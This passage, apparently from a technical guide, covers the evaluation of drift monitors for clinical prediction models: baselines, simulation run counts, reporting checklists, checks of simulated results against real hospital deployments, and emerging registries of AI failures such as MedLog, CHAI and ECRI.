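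For the readmission scenario, the first baseline never raises an alarm, and the second raises one at every hospital every six months. The third is a quarterly manual audit of 100 returning patients at each hospital. With follow-up, 76 patients a month return at each hospital, 36 of them flagged, so an audit normally finds about 47 flagged patients. If the audit raises an alarm when it finds 36 or fewer, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.5% per audit. After the change at hospital 3, only 27 of 82 returning patients are flagged, and each audit has a 78% chance of detecting the change.

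| Baseline | Delay at hospital 3 | Extra unflagged readmissions by then | False alarms, ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | No alarm in the remaining 24 months | 360 | 0 |
| Alarm every six months | 6 months | 90 | 56 |
| Quarterly audit | 4.9 months on average | 73 | About 1.5 |

The fixed schedule detects every abrupt change within the six-month window, so a benchmark that scored only recall would rank it first. The audit is a serious competitor, doing about as well as the invented Monitor B in the previous section, which took five months and raised two false alarms. The audit's delay includes the 30-day wait for outcomes.

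### How many runs are enough

A false-alarm rate from a simulation is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of runs. If the true probability is p, the 95% margin of error after R independent runs is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / R)

For a false-alarm probability of 5%, a margin of one percentage point requires 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 runs.

| Runs | Margin for a 5% false-alarm probability | Margin for an 80% detection probability |
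|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 points | 11.1 points |
| 500 | 1.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,825 | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 7,300 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |

With 50 runs, the margin is larger than the false-alarm probability. It also takes many runs without a false alarm to show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low. Lowering the 9% upper limit on the rate for Oda's monitor to 1% would take about 370 such runs.

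Each run contains ten hospitals, so 183 runs would provide 1,830 hospital histories. These histories are independent only if the hospitals' ordinary fluctuations are unrelated, which is unlikely in a bad winter for influenza. It is safer to count runs of the whole network rather than individual hospitals.

More runs can't make up for a lack of patients. Morris and colleagues point out that resampling a dataset gives results for an infinite population with exactly the same characteristics as that dataset. If the ten hospitals are unusual, 7,300 runs will give precise results that may not apply to other hospitals.

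The designer should choose the number of runs before seeing any results, because stopping when a favoured monitor is ahead would bias the comparison. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation of risk models, used a pilot to set its numbers of runs in advance. It also never replaced a run, even when none of the patients used to develop a model had the outcome. A monitoring benchmark should likewise keep runs in which a monitor crashes, and count any change the monitor misses because of the crash as missed.

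### What every report of results should state

- The benchmark version, the scenario files and the exact release of the patient data.
- The factors that differed between scenarios, which *Tidy simulation* (2025), a guide to simulation design, ranks among the most important things to show a reader.
- The clinical model's version, its performance at each hospital before any change, and its update schedule.
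- The monitor's code version and final settings, how many settings the team tried, and which hospitals it tuned them on.
- The data that the monitor used, including any expert labels.
- The number of runs, the seeds and the number of crashes.
- False alarms per hospital per year and the share of changes detected within one, three and six months, each with its margin of error.
- The same figures for the three baselines.
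- Separate results for each hospital, each kind of change and each number of affected hospitals.
- The number of submissions to the hidden test, with all their scores.
- The software versions, the computer and the running time.
- Who built the monitor, who designed the scenarios, who ran the test and who paid for it.

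## Checking simulated results against real deployments

A monitor can do well in a reproducible simulation and still fail in a hospital. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to clinical AI benchmarks in general in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They accept that benchmarks help researchers develop methods and find promising candidates. But they write that many models that topped benchmarks have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought real benefits. They therefore want hospitals to base deployment on other evidence, such as prospective studies, which follow a system in real use.

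*Position* states in one abstract that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness", and in a revised abstract that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The revised claim is easier to defend because even a very informative test can omit something that matters in a hospital.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bean and colleagues that found a gap of 61 percentage points between evaluation and deployment. Raman and colleagues attribute the gap to unstated assumptions rather than poor benchmark design. For example, real users ask unclear questions over several turns, which tests rarely reproduce. They add that no benchmark can settle certain assumptions, such as whether a substitute outcome matches the real one.

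Most of this evidence concerns language models, whose results depend on how people talk to them. The score of a monitor for a readmission model doesn't depend on conversation, but it does depend on other assumptions, such as how late outcomes arrive and how clinicians respond to flags. Stating these assumptions in a scenario file makes them easier to check, but they may still be wrong.

### What a simulation can rule out

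Simulation is most useful for rejecting monitors. A monitor that raises constant false alarms on unchanged simulated data will probably do the same on live data, which are messier. Simulation is also the only practical way to measure a low false-alarm rate. The 1,825 no-change runs in the readmission scenario cover 5,475 years at ten hospitals.

A hospital can check a model this way before the model goes live. In Bern, Noori and colleagues tracked the gap in AUROC between men and women for BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care. They divided the records of 212 patients into 18-day periods and used the first two to estimate the gap's normal mean and standard deviation. In early February 2026, the CUSUM chart reached 0.231, just above its limit of 0.225, and then fell back. They think small patient groups probably caused the spike.

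The chart's settings made a false alarm likely. It had an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and a limit of 4, so a single period more than 4.5 standard deviations above the mean would trigger an alarm. If the true mean and standard deviation were known and the data were normally distributed, this would happen by chance about three times in a million. But with both estimated from only two periods, the chance was about 8% for each later period. A simulation with the unit's real patient numbers would have exposed the problem.

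A good monitor can also fail a simulation whose scenarios are harder than real deployments. The designer should therefore vary the uncertain settings across their plausible range and reject a monitor only if it fails throughout. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) recommends using benchmarks as diagnostic instruments instead of goals. For a monitor, that means finding out which changes it misses and at which hospitals.

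Prospective studies would be better evidence, but they are rare even for clinical models. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three of the 1,357 had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Monitors are unlikely to be tested this way more often soon, so hospitals need less demanding ways to check a simulation against real use.

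### Comparing simulated and real patient streams

The designer can start by comparing the simulated stream with real records that played no part in building it. If the simulation uses records from 2023 and 2024, for example, the designer can compare it with 2025. The comparison should cover at least:

- the number of patients per day, including weekends and holidays
- the share of patients with the outcome in each month
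- the share of missing values for each input, and the age of the latest result

Seasonal changes in patient numbers can push a chart towards a false alarm. Suppose 115 patients return in each of three winter months instead of 100, and the model still misses 40% of them. The expected number missed rises from 40 to 46 a month, which adds about 0.7 a month to the CUSUM chart from the first section. By spring the chart is at 2.2, almost halfway to its limit of 5, although the model has not got worse. A simulation that leaves out these seasonal changes would make the chart look more reliable than it is.

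Missing data are harder to reproduce in simulation. Before BEACON went into use, researchers tested whether its predictions depended on how often doctors ordered measurements. They resampled the test data to simulate evenly spaced measurements and found only a minor effect. But they had excluded time points with missing blood pressure or lactate values, which are the cases where old results mislead the model. In live use, Noori and colleagues found the much larger effect described earlier, with predicted risk falling as the last lactate test got older. A designer should therefore compare the simulated stream with the hospital's full data feed, before anyone removes incomplete records.

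A simulation can match a deployment's totals and still omit cases that the model predicts poorly. Noori and colleagues' study of missed appointments in New York includes 2,914,264 predictions, of which only 2,122 were for evening appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of these, but they missed 58.5%. A simulated stream with no evening appointments would have almost the same overall rate of missed appointments, but it couldn't show what would happen if the clinics extended their evening hours.

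Lafrance and colleagues did part of this check on their artificial survey respondents, but they could not compare volume or seasonal patterns because the data had no time order. Even a perfect match would show only that the simulation reproduces ordinary conditions, not that the injected changes resemble real failures.

### Comparing monitors on real and injected changes

To check the injected changes, the designer can test the same monitors on historical events with known dates and see whether the monitors rank in the same order on both. The dates should come from a source other than the patient data. For the New York appointments, Noori and colleagues took the dates of severe weather from the US National Weather Service archive. Hospitals can also report when they changed record systems, as in MIMIC-III, or introduced a new laboratory kit, as at Clalit.

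The procedure has four steps:

1. List the events and their dates before running any monitor.
2. Set every monitor to the same false-alarm rate.
3. Measure the detection delays on the real events.
4. Inject an imitation of each event into a quiet period at the same hospital, and measure the delays again.

Simulating the same kind of change that occurred in the real deployment makes the comparison fairer, because a monitor that is good at detecting new record systems may be poor at detecting new treatments. If every monitor detects the simulated change in two weeks but takes three months to detect the real one, the simulated change is too easy to detect. This can happen even if the monitors rank in the same order on both.

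A matching order is weak evidence when there are few monitors. Three monitors would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and five monitors one time in 120. The ranking is also noisy if it is based on a single event, because each monitor then has only one real delay.

Two studies described earlier come close to this check. The chest X-ray study used both synthetic changes and a real event, the arrival of COVID-19, while the San Francisco study of an AI scribe used a single update with a known date.

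Hospitals mostly have dates for abrupt, planned events, such as a change of record system, and not for gradual changes, such as doctors ordering fewer tests over time. If monitors rank the same on real and injected changes of record system, that supports the benchmark's results for abrupt changes but provides little evidence about slow ones.

### Running a monitor silently

A hospital can also run the monitor on live data without showing its alarms to the staff who use the clinical model. The designer writes down beforehand how many alarms the simulation predicts, then compares this with the number the monitor actually raises.

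Suppose the simulation predicts one false alarm per hospital every three years. Ten hospitals should then have about 3.3 in a year. If false alarms are independent, the chance of eight or more is only 2%, so eight would be good evidence that the simulation was wrong. But if the true rate were twice the predicted one, the chance of eight or more would still be only 35%, and if it were three times as high, 78%. A year of silent deployment at ten hospitals can therefore reveal a badly wrong prediction but will often miss a moderate error.

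A year of live deployment provides little evidence about detection, because it may include only one harmful change or none. One solution is to give the monitor two copies of the live data, one of them with an injected change. The altered copy never reaches clinicians, so patients are not at risk. Evaluators know when the change begins, and the copy keeps the missing values, delays and patient numbers of the current live data.

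The clinical model should be in normal use during the test. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's alarms, compared with 60% at other times. The alarms may have prompted some of the tests, or doctors may have independently noticed the same decline in the patient. If the alarms did prompt tests, hiding the model's outputs would change the stream of laboratory results.

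The Bern hospital had changed its data system in 2024, so before releasing the clinical model BEACON, the researchers tested it on stored records from the new system and then ran it silently for a brief period, with its alerts hidden. After release, clinicians still complained of frequent alarms just after admission. The team confirmed from the logs that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour and began to suppress those. A short silent run is a useful test of the data connections, but it can miss problems that users notice quickly.

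*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone, and the two together. A silent run, in which staff don't see the monitor's alarms, allows the first two to be compared. If the monitor raises an alarm in March and staff discover the fault on their own in May, acting on the alarm could have revealed the fault two months earlier. If staff had already discovered it in February, the monitor added nothing. Someone outside the clinical team should review the alarms as they come in, with authority to end the test if patients may be at risk.

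### Who is collecting records of real failures

These checks need many more dated failures than researchers have now. Several organisations are building collections that might supply them.

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a common format for recording every use of a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields: a timestamped header, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal workings such as reasoning traces, the outputs, the outcomes, and user feedback. The system can add outcomes and feedback later. A benchmark designer could use such a log to rebuild the patient stream and see when each model version came into use.

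MedLog has no field for events outside the model, such as a new test kit or guideline, so hospitals would have to log those separately. Its four pilots lasted between 89 and 289 days, too short for a 36-month replay. In the Vietnamese pilot, the system created a record only if the predicted probability was above 50%, so the log doesn't include what the model predicted when it missed a patient's decline. A log meant for testing monitors has to include predictions below the threshold too.

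The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, plans to collect results instead of individual records. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said in 2025 that health systems would use agreed measures to report how each model performs locally (Fierce Healthcare, *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*). The 11 founding systems include Kaiser Permanente, Stanford Medicine and the Cleveland Clinic. At that time, they were still choosing the measures, and CHAI was deciding how to add the results to its registry.

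Such a registry could give benchmark designers realistic ranges for how much hospitals differ, but summary figures can hide the size and date of a failure. Suppose a hospital reports an average sensitivity of 0.55 over six months, down from 0.60. Monthly counts would show whether sensitivity fell by 0.05 for the whole period, which is within the tolerance, or by 0.15 in only the last two months, which is a harmful change.

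The FDA has awarded ECRI, a safety nonprofit, a contract for a system to track AI devices in use. Health Data Management reported that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work on 18 November 2026 but gave no timetable and named no hospitals. ECRI (2026) announced the award on 3 December. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) says the project will analyse at least 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. A single year of data includes only one winter, so it can't show whether a fall in performance is seasonal.

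ECRI also collects reports of individual errors and near misses, and in August 2026 it expanded its problem reporting network to cover AI. In its survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 35% weren't sure whether they had. If so many respondents can't tell, reports will miss many failures.

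An error report also gives the date of an incident, which may be long after the fault began. Even at its normal sensitivity, the readmission model misses 40 of every 100 returning patients, so one missed patient does not show that its sensitivity has changed.

| Source | What it records | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| MedLog (Noori and colleagues) | Individual uses of a model, with times | Depends on each hospital; records without identities where rules allow |
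| CHAI registry, as planned in 2025 | Agreed performance measures at each health system | Results in a public registry |
| ECRI's FDA project | Device performance over time | Dashboards and evaluation reports |
| ECRI's reporting network | Suspected errors and near misses | Hazard alerts; individual reports stay confidential |

### Sharing failures in a usable form

A scenario needs the onset of a failure and patient data from before and after it, but none of these plans guarantees both. ECRI promises strict confidentiality for *Report a Device Problem*, which encourages people to report but keeps the details from benchmark designers. MedLog comes closest, but removing identities from its records could also remove the true dates, as happened with the public intensive care databases. A hospital could instead shift all its dates by the same secret number of days. This would preserve the order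 of patients and the detection delay, although anyone who knew the true date of one event could work out all the others.

Hospitals could also publish a short description of each failure without any patient records. It should include:

- the earliest and latest possible onset, and the evidence for both
- the dates on which staff noticed the failure and fixed it
- what changed, and which hospitals and models it affected
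- monthly counts of patients, flags, outcomes and correct flags before and after

When the date a fault began is uncertain, a range of dates is better than a guess. If a fault began between 1 and 31 March and a monitor raised an alarm on 15 May, the delay was between 45 and 75 days. A designer could use the monthly counts to inject a change of similar size into other records. Hospitals should describe harmless changes in the same way.

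This work needs funding. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals and medical groups told the FDA that monitoring should be the manufacturers' responsibility and that many hospitals lack the resources. Manufacturers can see the same product at many sites, but they have an obvious reason not to publish its failures. The ARPA-H programme PRECISE-AI might produce some dated cases, since its main measure requires them. ECRI's project will recruit hospitals until March 2027, according to Yesil, so ECRI could still ask them to log the date of every software update, new test kit and coding change from the day they join.
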